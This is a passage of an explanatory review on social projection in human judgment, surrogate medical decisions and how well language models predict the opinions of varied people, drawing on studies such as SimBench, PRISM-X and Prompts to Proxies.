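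The effect is a difference between two groups' estimates, so it can occur even when people don't overestimate how many others agree with them, despite what its name suggests. The students who preferred to write alone underestimated their own majority by 13 points. A 17-point gap also doesn't prove bad reasoning, since Ann's and Bob's estimates were 33 points apart when each correctly treated their own answer as a sample of one. It is unclear whether the students' choices influenced their estimates or the reverse. They made their estimates before stating their own choices, so some may have agreed to the advertisement because they thought most people would.

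### Projecting too little and too much

*Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy* (Hoch, 1987) tested whether people would predict others better by relying on themselves less. Participants predicted the attitudes of the average married American consumer, the average student at their graduate school, or their own spouse. Hoch then calculated how much weight each participant should have given their own attitudes, alongside whatever else they knew about the target. 65% of participants should have given their own attitudes more weight than they did. When predicting consumers, 63% gave their own attitudes too much weight, compared with 16% for fellow students and 24% for spouses.

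Some participants assumed more agreement than there was, yet would have predicted more accurately by projecting more. According to Hoch, they had trouble finding other useful information about the target and applying it consistently. Suppose a woman's opinions correlate at 0.5 with her husband's, while her predictions of his opinions correlate at 0.6 with her own. She assumes too much agreement, but if everything else in her predictions is guesswork, they correlate with his real opinions at only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If she gave her own answers as her predictions, the correlation would be 0.5.

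Krueger and Clement asked 122 Brown University students whether they agreed with 40 statements from a personality questionnaire, such as "I like poetry", and later asked them to estimate what percentage of adults would agree with each. Some students first read a warning that people give higher estimates for statements they agree with, some saw the true percentage after each estimate, some had both kinds of help, and the rest had neither. For every statement, the students who agreed gave a higher average estimate than those who disagreed. The gap averaged 12.7 percentage points without help and 9.1 with both kinds, a reduction too small to be statistically reliable.

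The two findings are consistent. In Krueger and Clement's experiment, a student's own answers had an average correlation of 0.18 with the statements' real popularity. The students' estimates correlated at 0.35 with their own answers, but at only 0.07 with real popularity. This is close to 0.35 × 0.18, or about 0.06, so nearly all of their accuracy came from projection. When Krueger and Clement controlled for the students' own answers, the correlation fell to 0.01. A student who gave the same high estimate for every statement they agreed with and the same low estimate for the rest would have achieved an average correlation of 0.18 with real popularity. As in Hoch's study, the students' own answers were the best information they had, and their other ideas about people made their predictions worse.

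The students nevertheless exaggerated the differences in popularity. If each student agreed with about half the statements, the correlations and the spread of the percentages imply that the statements a student agreed with were about 6 points more popular than the others, but the students' estimates differed by about 14 points. Their estimates would have been more accurate if they had still based them on their own answers but kept them much closer together. Seeing the true percentages made their estimates less extreme and reduced their average error from about 22 points to about 19. The warning alone made no difference to the error. It also matters who is being predicted. Krueger and Clement's students were predicting adults in general, who are more like the consumers in Hoch's study than like the spouses or fellow students.

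People clearly project too much once they have good evidence about others. In another of Krueger and Clement's experiments, 222 students read about a study that asked Stanford students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. They estimated what percentage had agreed, then revised their estimates after hearing about one, three and finally 20 participants, all of whom had agreed. At first, students who would have worn the board gave estimates 20 percentage points higher than those who would have refused. After 20 reports, the willing students estimated 67% and the others 52%. If they had started by treating all levels of agreement as equally likely, and had counted their own answer as one more report, their estimates should have been 96% and 91%.

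Part of this error comes from a general reluctance to learn from samples. A separate group of 97 students imagined drawing 20 blue chips in a row from an urn of unknown contents. On average they estimated that 84% of the chips were blue, when the correct answer was 95%. Some of the students who read about the advertising boards may also have doubted that 20 people in a row would agree to wear one.

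A simpler experiment compared how much people rely on their own answer and on one other person's. Krueger and Clement asked 97 students whether they agreed that criticism hurt them terribly, and told each of them how one randomly chosen person had answered. A student's own answer changed their estimate of the percentage who agreed by 21 points, and the other person's changed it by about 10. When the two answers conflicted, students should have estimated about 50% whichever answer was theirs, but those who agreed with the statement estimated 59% and those who disagreed estimated 47%. Students also expected the other person to project, but didn't correct for their own projection.

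### Whether people adjust to the target

Someone whose opinions are typical should project more than someone whose opinions are unusual. In Krueger and Clement's first experiment, the correlation between how typical a student's answers were and how strongly they projected was 0.003. The least typical students projected as much as everyone else, so they overestimated agreement with themselves the most. An AI with unusual values would also overestimate agreement with itself if it projected as much as these students did.

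People make some allowance for who the target is. Krueger and Clement cite an earlier experiment in which people projected too much when predicting the general population or their own gender, but not when predicting the other gender. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports a similar difference between partners and strangers. About 80 people predicted the opinions of their romantic partner and of someone they had just met. Without special instructions, their predictions correlated with their own opinions at 0.36 for partners and 0.19 for strangers, and with the target's real opinions at 0.33 for partners and 0.07 for strangers.

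People can also project onto someone who has made the opposite choice. Orhun and Urminsky (2013), in *Conditional Projection*, surveyed 72 student supporters of Barack Obama shortly before the 2008 presidential election, as well as 351 registered voters, 153 of whom answered again after the first debate. Obama voters who had a better opinion of his opponent, John McCain, thought that McCain voters had a better opinion of Obama. Those who liked Obama more thought that McCain voters liked McCain more. People thus assumed that the other side felt about its chosen and rejected candidates as they felt about their own. Raileanu and colleagues' agents do something similar when they run their own network with the two players' goals swapped. Orhun and Urminsky compared people's estimates only with their own ratings, so the study doesn't show whether this kind of projection makes the estimates more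 accurate.

People's expectations of others can also differ, on average, from their own preferences. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) had one player repeatedly choose between two ways of paying themselves and a second player, with payoffs from 1 to 5. In each round, the second player predicted the choice and then saw it. On average, choosers disliked being ahead of the other player more than being behind, but predictors initially expected the reverse. If everyone had used full projection, the average prediction would have matched the average preference.

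This mismatch resembles the cynicism of the husbands and wives who expected their spouses to claim more credit than they did, and suggests that the predictors had a theory of what people are like. However, a difference in averages cannot rule out weak projection by individuals, who might start from a shared theory and adjust it slightly towards themselves. Stanley and colleagues also found that a model with a continuous range of motives described the predictions better than more than 15,000 models that sorted people into types. People may therefore make finer distinctions than the simplest type models allow, at least in this game.

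### Learning what another person likes

The effect of projection also depends on how much a person can learn about the target. Tarantola, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), in *Prior preferences beneficially influence social and non-social learning*, asked 31 hungry participants to bid for snacks. They then learned, by guessing, which snack an earlier participant had chosen from each of 20 pairs. Each pair came up 30 times. After every guess, the screen showed the right answer with 80% probability and the wrong one otherwise.

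Participants made more mistakes on pairs where the other person's taste differed from their own. These extra mistakes were most common at the beginning but continued in the last ten rounds, after participants had stopped improving. In the model that best fitted their choices and response times, participants' own preferences influenced their starting belief, which evidence could correct, and also biased every choice towards the snack they preferred.

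Tarantola and colleagues then simulated people learning one another's real preferences. A learner that started from its own preferences was 7.2 percentage points more accurate on the first guess than a neutral learner, but this advantage almost disappeared as evidence came in. With both effects as strong as in the experiment, the advantage over the whole task was 0.69 points. It rose to 1.8 points when only 60% of the feedback was correct. When the simulation made other people's preferences random, projection reduced accuracy, but by less than it had increased accuracy with the real preferences. Projection is therefore most useful when evidence is scarce or unreliable, as the pooling formulas imply.

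A second group of 30 people did the same task without knowing that the answers were someone's choices, and showed the same bias. Liking a snack seems to make it easier to learn that it is the right answer, whether or not people know that the answer is another person's choice. The experiment therefore cannot show that people use themselves as a model of others. The group that knew about the other person did better on the first guess, apparently because they considered which snacks were popular. Across both groups, leaving out ties, the right answer was the snack the participant preferred about 59% of the time and the more popular snack about 63% of the time.

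People can also use values they don't share, if they already know them. In a brain-imaging experiment reported in *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain* (Collette, Pauli and colleagues, 2017), 43 participants learned the food preferences of two players, one with tastes like theirs and one with different tastes. They then watched each player choose between slot machines that gave out three foods with different probabilities. They saw which machines the player chose but not which foods came out. On a third of the turns, the participants chose a machine themselves, knowing they might have to eat the food it gave out.

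Participants chose their own best machine about equally often after watching either player, even though copying the player with different tastes would have got them food they disliked. They were worse at telling the middle machine from the worst one after watching the player with different tastes. When each person's machines were ranked by their own tastes, the players' and participants' choices correlated at 0.7 for the player with similar tastes and 0.6 for the other, a difference that was only just significant on a one-tailed test (p = 0.04).

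A model that inferred which foods each machine gave out fitted the participants' choices better than models that imitated the player, including models that could reverse the imitation when the player's tastes differed from the participant's. Activity in part of the prefrontal cortex also tracked the value of each choice to the player rather than to the participant. The experiment shows that people can keep someone else's values separate from their own, but it didn't test how well people guess those values from their own, because the experimenters had taught the participants the players' values and checked that they knew them.

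### Imagining and asking

If people are alike, another person's report of an experience can be more useful than trying to imagine it oneself. In *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, Gilbert and colleagues (2009) asked undergraduates to predict how they would feel about a five-minute speed date (25 participants) or an evaluation by a peer (88 participants). They predicted more accurately when they knew only how another undergraduate had reacted than when they had information about the event. Participants and independent judges expected the opposite. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* reports that accuracy improved by 30 to 60%.

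The estimator and the target in these experiments were the same person at different times, so nobody had to predict another person's values. If the other undergraduate was in effect a random member of the same population, using their report to predict the participant's reaction would give a mean squared error of 2τ² + σ². Imagining the event must have produced a larger error. The students probably reacted quite similarly to short, familiar kinds of experience, and a stranger's report would be less useful in a more varied population.

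Eyal and colleagues tested whether people predict others more accurately when they try to take the other person's perspective. About 68% of 336 people surveyed expected this to help. Across 25 experiments, with tasks such as reading emotions from faces and predicting a partner's tastes, it slightly reduced accuracy, by about 0.23 standard deviations overall. In seven of the experiments, some participants were told to base their predictions on their own responses. They projected considerably more than participants given no instructions, but they were not significantly less accurate. This suggests that what people use instead of their own view is often no more accurate.

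The last experiment compared perspective-taking with asking. In each of 104 couples, one partner predicted on a seven-point scale how strongly the other would agree with 20 statements from Hoch's study. Some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were their partner. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements.

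| Method | Average error | Correlation with partner's answers | Exactly right, out of 20 | Number they thought were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any strategy | 1.46 | 0.50 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Taking the partner's perspective | 1.71 | 0.39 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asking about the even-numbered statements | 1.15 | 0.65 | 7.4 | 14.5 |
| Asking about the odd-numbered statements | 1.21 | 0.66 | 6.4 | 13.5 |
| Asking about all the statements | 0.88 | 0.81 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

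Asking reduced the average error by 40%, but predictors who had asked were not reliably more confident than those who had not. Asking about half the statements improved predictions only for that half, because Hoch had chosen statements whose answers were largely unrelated to one another. The test favoured asking because the partner answered the same statements twice within minutes. Answers to deeper questions about values might be less stable. Asking may also have changed the predictors' own opinions, which were closer to their partners' in the group that discussed everything.

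Projecting their own opinions completely would have made these couples' predictions less accurate, whereas according to Eyal and colleagues it would have made the married people in Hoch's study more accurate. Among predictors who could use any strategy, their own answers differed from their partner's by 1.77 points on average, while their predictions were off by 1.46 points. Their own answers correlated with their partner's at 0.31, and their predictions did so at 0.50. If we treat these average correlations as if they described a single predictor, the best mix of predictions and own answers would have raised the correlation from 0.50 to about 0.52, so projecting a little more would have helped far less than asking did.

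### Relatives who decide for patients

When a patient can no longer say what they want, doctors usually turn to a surrogate, often a close relative, who tries to make the choice the patient would have made. Researchers test surrogates by asking patients what treatment they would want in imagined situations and separately asking surrogates to predict the answers. Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 such studies in 2006. According to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, the studies included 151 scenarios, 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, and 19,526 paired answers. More than 90% of the scenarios involved treatment needed to keep the patient alive.

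Surrogates correctly predicted patients' wishes 68% of the time, according to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*. Surrogates chosen by patients did no better than those assigned by law. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a more recent review, gives a median accuracy of 71% across studies, with a range of 33% to 100%.

Surrogates could be right 68% of the time without knowing anything about the individual patient. Suppose 80% of surrogates and 80% of patients would want a treatment, and each surrogate predicts that the patient wants what they would want for themselves. If the surrogates' wishes are independent of the patients', their predictions will be right 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Someone who predicted "yes" for every patient would be right 80% of the time.

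*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* covers 200 pairs of patients and surrogates and four choices about imagined strokes, each between a clot-dissolving drug and an alternative. The table compares the surrogates' accuracy with the accuracy of predicting that every patient would give the most common answer. The fourth row follows from the surrogates' overall accuracy of 76.5%.

| Alternative to the drug | Surrogates correct | Most common answer correct |
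|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| A procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% |
| A standard randomised trial | 74% | 78.5% |
| An adaptive randomised trial | 49% | 58% |

Predicting the most common answer was more accurate every time, though it had the advantage of being based on the same patients it predicted. In practice, someone would have to survey similar patients first. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), ranged from 0.18 down to −0.02. The surrogates were highly accurate in the first scenario almost entirely because nearly everyone wanted the drug.

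Measuring how much surrogates project their own wishes onto patients is harder, because a study has to ask surrogates what they would want for themselves. A surrogate who wrongly predicts that a patient would want to be kept alive may be projecting, or may have misunderstood the patient's wishes. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* concludes that surrogates try to respect their partners' wishes but cannot put their own completely aside. It also suggests that differences in attitudes to risk explain some of the errors. Surrogates may also be aiming for something other than what the patient would choose. In one survey cited in *Prediction of life-story narrative*, 78% of surrogates, mostly educated white women in the United States, said they focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences.

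Talking about treatment beforehand has had mixed results. Shalowitz and colleagues found no significant improvement overall, but two older studies in the dementia review did. In a 1994 study of 50 pairs, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were more accurate. In a 1997 study of 60 pairs, surrogates who had listened to the patient discuss their values with a researcher were also more accurate. Hoch's couples who discussed half of the statements improved only on that half, which suggests a reason for the inconsistency. A general conversation about dying may do little to help surrogates predict what the patient would want for a particular treatment.

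None of these studies can compare a surrogate's prediction with what an incapacitated patient wants at the time, because nobody can ask the patient. The patient's earlier answer is the best available standard, but a person's wishes may change with illness.

Using the most common answer also has a serious drawback, because it is wrong for every patient in the minority. In the standard-trial scenario, 43 of the 200 patients would have joined the trial. The surrogates identified nine of them, and the most common answer would have identified none. Of the patients whose surrogates predicted they would join, 33% wanted to, compared with 21.5% of all patients. The surrogate's prediction was therefore some evidence about the patient, but too weak to outweigh what most patients wanted. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews in which 21 of 26 experienced surrogates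 supported using algorithms to predict patients' preferences, but a major theme was that surrogates should still decide how to make the treatment decision.

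## How well language models predict the judgments of varied people

A language model learns by predicting text written by millions of people, so its training data contain far more evidence about other people's opinions than any spouse or neighbour has seen. It can also answer half a million questions without fatigue. If one model could predict the judgments of a whole town, an estimator would hardly need to ask the residents anything. How well this works depends on the task the model is given.

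### Three ways to ask

The simplest way to predict people's judgments with a language model is to ask it to evaluate the flood barrier and use its answer for everyone. This is full projection by an estimator that does not live in the town. A second way is to describe a person, such as a 60-year-old tenant with conservative views, and ask the model to answer as that person would. This description, called a persona, works like a type. A third way is to show the model some of a person's past judgments and ask it to predict the next one. This resembles pooling, because the model combines expectations about people in general with evidence about the target.

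The match with the three approaches is loose. Even the model's "own" answer reflects other people's opinions, because the model learned from their writing. When it answers as the tenant, it may be using what tenants have written or only adjusting its usual answer.

Researchers can also ask a model directly what percentage of tenants would support the barrier, without having it role-play them. According to the research summary in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), models are better at describing a group's answers this way than at simulating those answers.

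### Predicting a population's answers

*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) combines 20 datasets into a standard test of such descriptions. The datasets contain answers from people in more than 130 countries to questions about politics, moral dilemmas, gambles, personality and general knowledge. For each of 7,167 questions, the model has to predict what share of respondents chose each option. In another 6,343 cases, it has to do this for a single group, such as people aged 30 to 49.

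The SimBench score compares the model's error with the error of a guess that gives every option an equal share. It measures both errors by total variation distance (TVD), this time between two sets of shares instead of two sets of credences:

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(people, model) / average TVD(people, equal shares))

The average covers all the questions in the same dataset. A perfect prediction scores 100, and a negative score means the model did worse than the equal-shares guess does on average. Suppose 70% of a town supports the barrier and 30% opposes it. The equal-shares guess is off by 0.2. If 0.2 is also the dataset's average, a model that predicts 85% support is off by 0.15 and scores 25. A model that predicts 95% support is off by 0.25 and scores −25, even though it correctly predicts the majority.

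Hu and colleagues tested 45 models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had the best score, 40.80, which means its error was about 40% lower than that of a guess that uses no information. GPT-4.1 followed with 34.55 and DeepSeek-R1 with 34.52. Most of the others scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. Larger models did better, but each further gain required multiplying the model's size. Giving models more time to reason made no meaningful difference.

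Scores also varied widely by topic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67.2 on American opinion surveys, 5.5 on choices between gambles and −38.2 on the Moral Machine, which asks whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. Predictions were less accurate for particular groups than for whole populations answering the same questions. Scores fell by 1.2 points for groups defined by gender, 5.0 for political groups and 9.9 for groups defined by how religious they are. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ a lot, so the drop is probably smaller on ordinary questions.

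### Where people agree and where they differ

Developers usually train a model in two stages. The first produces a base model, which has only learned to predict text. The second, instruction tuning, trains it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their tuned versions and sorted the questions by how divided people's answers were. They measured this division by normalised entropy, which is 0 if everyone chooses the same option and 1 if people divide evenly among the options.

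Tuning improved the score by up to 40 points on the questions with the most agreement. The benefit shrank steadily as people became more divided, and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, which on a yes-or-no question is a split of about 76 to 24. Above that, the tuned models did worse than the base models.

Entropy measures disagreement in multiple-choice answers, much as spread does for numerical evaluations, so this result is directly relevant to homogeneity. Training on text penalises a model for giving a low probability to anything people actually write, which encourages it to cover the full range of opinion. Tuning rewards it for concentrating on the answers that raters like best. Like full projection, a concentrated prediction is accurate only for a homogeneous population. Tuning a model to be a better assistant can therefore make it less accurate at predicting the judgments of a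 population that disagrees.

The scoring method may exaggerate this pattern. A guess that gives every answer an equal share scores above zero on questions that are more divided than the dataset's average, so a base model that spreads its predictions evenly can beat a tuned one there without having any more information about the respondents. Hu and colleagues also read a base model's prediction from the probabilities it gave to each answer, but asked tuned models to state percentages. They estimate that tuning still helped on balance, directly adding 6.46 points, probably because tuned models follow the instructions better, and subtracting 1.74 points by making predictions less varied.

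Gürdal and Torul (2026) got a similar result when they compared 15 models from three generations with a panel of leading economists on 885 statements about economic policy. The models mostly agreed with the consensus when there was one, but did systematically worse when the economists disagreed.

### Variety within groups

Many studies ask a model to play survey respondents one at a time, then compare its answers with those from a real survey. The simulated answers usually vary too little. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) reports that in a collection of social science experiments, the standard deviation of a fine-tuned model's answers was typically 0.49 times that of people's answers. For 28 of the outcomes, the model gave every simulated person the same answer. In four datasets, the model used fewer of the available answers than people did on 75% to 99% of the questions.

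Shrinking predictions towards the average can make them more accurate for individuals, so low variance is not always a mistake. If a model's predictions correlate at ρ with people's answers, their squared error is smallest when their standard deviation is ρ times the real one. A ratio of 0.49 would be ideal for predicting individuals if the correlation were also 0.49. The same predictions would still be misleading as a substitute for a survey, because anyone who estimated τ² from them would think the population far more homogeneous than it is.

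*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports what looks like the opposite problem, that models exaggerate how much a person's group determines their opinions. In the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, political views explain about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles, compared with 60 to 69% in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in the survey, but 67% in one model's answers.

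Both problems can occur together. Suppose real opinions have a spread of 1, with 0.1 between political groups and 0.9 within them. If a model's answers have a total spread of 0.25, 65% of it between groups, then the spread is 0.16 between groups and 0.09 within them. In the model's answers, the groups differ somewhat more than they really do, but the spread within them is only about a tenth of the real spread. This example combines figures from different models and surveys, so it is only an illustration. A planner who relied on such answers would expect conservatives to be nearly unanimous about the barrier when they were almost as divided as the rest of the town.

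One cause is that a persona leaves out most of what makes people differ. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) points out that a model can't distinguish between two people with the same demographic profile, even if they differ in tastes, skills and finances. More information about each person helps. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), simulated people varied more on all four scales of retirement attitudes when the model had a real person's other survey answers than when it had only seven demographic facts. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025), a review of social simulation, warns that telling a model more forcefully to depart from its usual answers often produces stereotypes instead of realistic variety.

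Letting simulated people talk to one another can further distort how much they agree, in either direction. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found that groups of simulated people reached unanimous answers more often than the human groups they were based on. When the researchers changed the puzzle's details so that the models could not rely on a memorised solution, the near-unanimous answers were mostly wrong. On a subjective task, the simulated groups agreed less than the human groups did.

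### Rebuilding a population from weighted personas

If a model's personas do not vary in the same proportions as real people, an estimator can reweight them. In *Prompts to Proxies*, Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025) first generate up to 300 personas from a list of attributes such as ideology, temperament and values, favouring attributes that make the personas disagree. They then weight the personas so that their combined answers match the real population's answers on questions where those are known. A penalty on the weights removes all but a small set of personas, whose weighted answers are the prediction for new questions.

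Suppose 60% of the town's voters supported the barrier and 70% supported the pump. Persona A supports only the barrier, B supports only the pump, and C supports both. Giving them weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 reproduces both results. If only persona A supports a new drainage tax, the predicted support for the tax is 30%. Wang and colleagues use many more questions and personas, so the fit is approximate.

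Wang and colleagues tested the method on 14 surveys from the American Trends Panel, a representative panel run by the Pew Research Center. The mean squared error on new questions was 0.014, so the predicted share for an answer was typically off by about 12 percentage points. Personas built from census data had an error of 0.029, and personas from a model simply told to make them diverse had an error of 0.025, even though they weighted both sets in the same way. The weights also mattered, since giving all the personas equal weight raised the error from 0.009 to 0.033 on one survey about science.

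An error of 0.014 is about what you would expect from asking 18 random people a yes-or-no question in an evenly divided population (0.25/18 ≈ 0.014). The method also needs real answers to other questions in the same survey. Wang and colleagues used 85% of each survey's questions to build and weight the set, then predicted the answers to the remaining 15%.

Personas can help predict a population's answers without resembling that population. Wang and colleagues took personas generated for the United States, reweighted them to match answers from Hong Kong, and predicted Hong Kong's answers more accurately overall than with personas generated for Hong Kong. The American personas disagreed with one another more, so reweighting them could produce a wider range of combined answers. The Hong Kong personas often did better on the questions where the two places really differed.

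This approach doesn't sort residents into types. Several sets of weights can reproduce the same survey, so a weight of 0.3 on persona A doesn't mean that 30% of residents think like A. The council can use the method to predict how many residents support the drainage tax, but not whether Bob does.

### Predicting particular people

Predicting what one person would say is the harder test for value learning. In *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk, Liu and colleagues invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated AI responses two years earlier. Each participant talked to four AI models side by side without knowing which was which, and then ranked them. GPT-4o also simulated each participant from their demographic details and their own descriptions of their values and how they wanted AI to behave. In one version it ranked the models after reading the participant's real conversations, and in the other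 after holding its own.

| Predictor | Favourite model correct | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 25% | 50% |
| GPT-4o after its own conversations | 32.3% | about 56% |
| GPT-4o after reading the person's conversations | 40.1% | about 61% |
| The person's own ratings | 68.8% | about 79% |

The last row shows how well participants' scores for the four models agreed with their own rankings. The percentages of pairs follow from the reported rank correlations if there were no ties. Both versions of GPT-4o beat chance but fell well short of participants' own consistency.

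Chance is a weak baseline, though. Based on the odds that Kirk and colleagues report, the most popular model should have come first in about a third of the human rankings. Always naming that model would therefore have worked about as well as GPT-4o did after its own conversations. Only the version that read the real conversations did clearly better than that.

The simulated rankings reproduced the overall popularity of the four models almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. With only four models to compare, these correlations are less impressive than they sound, but they show that errors about individuals can mostly cancel out in the total.

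Kirk and colleagues trained one of the experiment's four models on everyone's earlier ratings pooled together, and another on the same ratings with an adjustment for each person. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the pooled model 4.3 points above the untrained model and the personalized model 5.8 points above it. About three-quarters of the benefit thus came from what people had in common, although Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled model may also have adapted to individuals indirectly, because people with different preferences tend to ask about different things.

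In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked 32 trained evaluators to compare pairs of AI responses for helpfulness, harmlessness or both, and to choose the first response, the second or neither. Four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Amazon Nova Premier) then predicted each evaluator's other judgments from up to eight examples of that person's past judgments. Some examples included the evaluator's explanation or a record of what they had clicked on and read.

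With no examples, the models' own judgments matched the evaluators' on average 45.2% of the time on harmlessness and 49.6% on helpfulness. Examples raised these averages to 48.0% and 51.0%. The evaluator's own examples worked better than other people's, by about 3 and 4 percentage points, so the models learned something about the individual. Adding explanations to the examples helped most, while records of clicks and reading often made predictions worse. The best consistent result came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight explained examples, which reached 58.1% on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness.

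But He and colleagues also tried a rule that ignores the responses being judged and predicts that each evaluator will always give their own most frequent answer. This rule was about as accurate as their method, which uses a language model that reads the responses. Their method was 1.9 points less accurate on harmlessness and 4.2 points more accurate on helpfulness, and neither difference was statistically reliable.

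Evaluators who disagreed with the others more often were harder to predict on both tasks. When an evaluator disagreed with the majority, the method predicted their answer correctly 36 to 37% of the time. He and colleagues note that a prediction based on the majority would always fail in these cases, but picking one of the three answers at random would succeed 33% of the time.

Past judgments may help more if the model sees the right ones. In *PACIFIC*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) grouped preferences by the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They generated 1,200 preferences, each expressing a high or low level of one trait and paired with a multiple-choice question about what someone with that preference would want. The model then had to answer a question using five preferences from other areas of life. For example, it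 might have to infer a person's taste in holidays from their taste in films.

| Preferences shown to Gemma-3-4B | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 25.75% |
| Five expressing various traits | 29.25% |
| Five expressing the relevant trait | 63.00% |
| Five chosen by an ordinary search for similar text | 30.25% |
| Five chosen by a search trained to match traits | 43.00% |

The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro got 99.25% right when given preferences that expressed the relevant trait. In this test, it was easy to use a type once someone had supplied the correct label, but hard to find the right evidence without labels.

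However, the test assumes much of what it would need to show about real people. Zhao and colleagues generated the preferences and the correct answers from the same traits, so the traits were bound to predict the answers. The 15 people they asked to check the material mostly approved of the answers written for their own dominant trait. But real people are less consistent than generated examples, and an introvert may still love rooftop parties.

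Choosing the most helpful description of a person after seeing the results can also make a method look better than it is. In *ROBOTEQ 3.0*, Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026) recorded what ten people wanted a robot to do in 1,800 situations. Profiles from a 78-item questionnaire improved the tested models' predictions. For example, Qwen3.5-27B's score rose from 64.1 to 73.9 out of 100. These figures use whichever version of the profile worked best for each person and model, so some of the improvement probably comes from picking the best of several noisy results. In practice, an estimator would have to choose the version before knowing the person's judgments.

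### Whether models project their own views

Projection would pull a model's predictions towards the answers it gives as itself. Kim and colleagues (2025) found the false consensus effect in popular language models. The effect alone does not prove bad reasoning in models or in people, but a model has less reason than a resident to assume its own answers are typical.

Other evidence is indirect. Even the best models in SimBench did worse than the equal-shares guess on a test of Machiavellian attitudes, where tuned models are supposed to disapprove of many of the answers people give. Zhao and colleagues found that Gemma could recognise a high level of any trait from someone's preferences, but recognised low levels at most 40% of the time. They think tuning taught the model to treat low scores as unflattering and so avoid giving them. In *Prompts to Proxies*, personas generated with Google's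 Gemini models gave answers closer to American opinion than to Hong Kong opinion.

In PRISM-X, the users GPT-4o simulated also behaved differently from real participants. They favored general topics such as remote work and universal basic income, while real participants also raised abortion, immigration and recent news. Their flattery averaged 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 1.2 for real users. The order of the models on the screen made little difference to people, but after its own conversations GPT-4o ranked the first model best 45% of the time and the last only 7% of the time. These errors come from the estimator, not the target. Not all of them are projection of values, however, because a preference for whichever model comes first isn't evidence of what GPT-4o approves of.

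*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports a pattern of internal activity that predicts which tasks a model prefers as its usual assistant self. The same pattern also predicted the preferences of other personas the model played. This suggests that a model partly reuses one system of evaluation with different inputs, much as simulation theorists think people do. A shared system can still produce different preferences, so the finding doesn't show that the assistant's preferences distort the persona's.

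Models have less need to project when they are given a person's actual view. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked six models to predict how 391 people in the UK would change their opinions after reading Reddit comments. When given each person's starting opinion, five of the six models showed no consistent bias in either direction, although the size of their errors for individuals varied considerably. Pohl and colleagues concluded that such simulations are unreliable without realistic starting opinions.

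### Newer models

The leading models in SimBench and PRISM-X date from 2024 and 2025. SimBench scores rose with general knowledge and reasoning ability, so newer models might do better, but the evidence so far is mixed. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash and found only modest gains from newer models. Smaller models often did better than larger ones. OpenAI's smallest averaged 60.3 out of 100, while GPT-4.1 and two versions of GPT-5 averaged 56.5.

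*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) measured how closely simulated users behave like real ones when they ask an AI assistant for help. Averaged over six measures, Gemini 3 Pro scored 67.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 61.7, while the older and much smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 69.6. People scored 92.7, but they talked to a different assistant, so the gap is approximate. Both studies test whether a model can act like a person, which is a different skill from stating what percentage of people would agree. They don't show whether these models would also score higher on SimBench.

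Models can already predict some averages well. According to Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, models such as GPT-4 predicted the results of many social science experiments surprisingly well in a 2026 *Nature* study led by Ashwini Ashokkumar. An experiment's result is usually a difference between two group averages, so a model can predict it without knowing how much the people in each group vary.

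### What a prediction costs

PRISM-X paid participants £12 an hour for an average of 52 minutes, or about £10.40 each. Each participant provided about 128 judgments, at a cost of about 8 pence per judgment. In *Prompts to Proxies*, a survey of roughly 100 questions cost about $0.80, or less than one cent per question.

For 50 questions about the town, the second method would cost about 40 cents. Asking 18 people each question would give roughly the same accuracy on evenly divided questions and cost about £72. Asking all 10,000 residents would cost about £40,000. PRISM-X used an online panel, and recruiting randomly chosen residents would cost more. The 40 cents does not include the cost of collecting the real survey answers that *Prompts to Proxies* needs to set its weights.

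The savings are less clear for individuals. In *PersonaJudge*, explanations took about five times as long to collect per item as records of clicks and reading. Adding explanations to past judgments raised average accuracy from 48.9% to 50.5% on harmlessness and from 50.1% to 53.7% on helpfulness. If an estimator needs only a few of someone's judgments, asking for them directly might be a better use of that time.

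## Whether behaviour reveals values without assuming similarity

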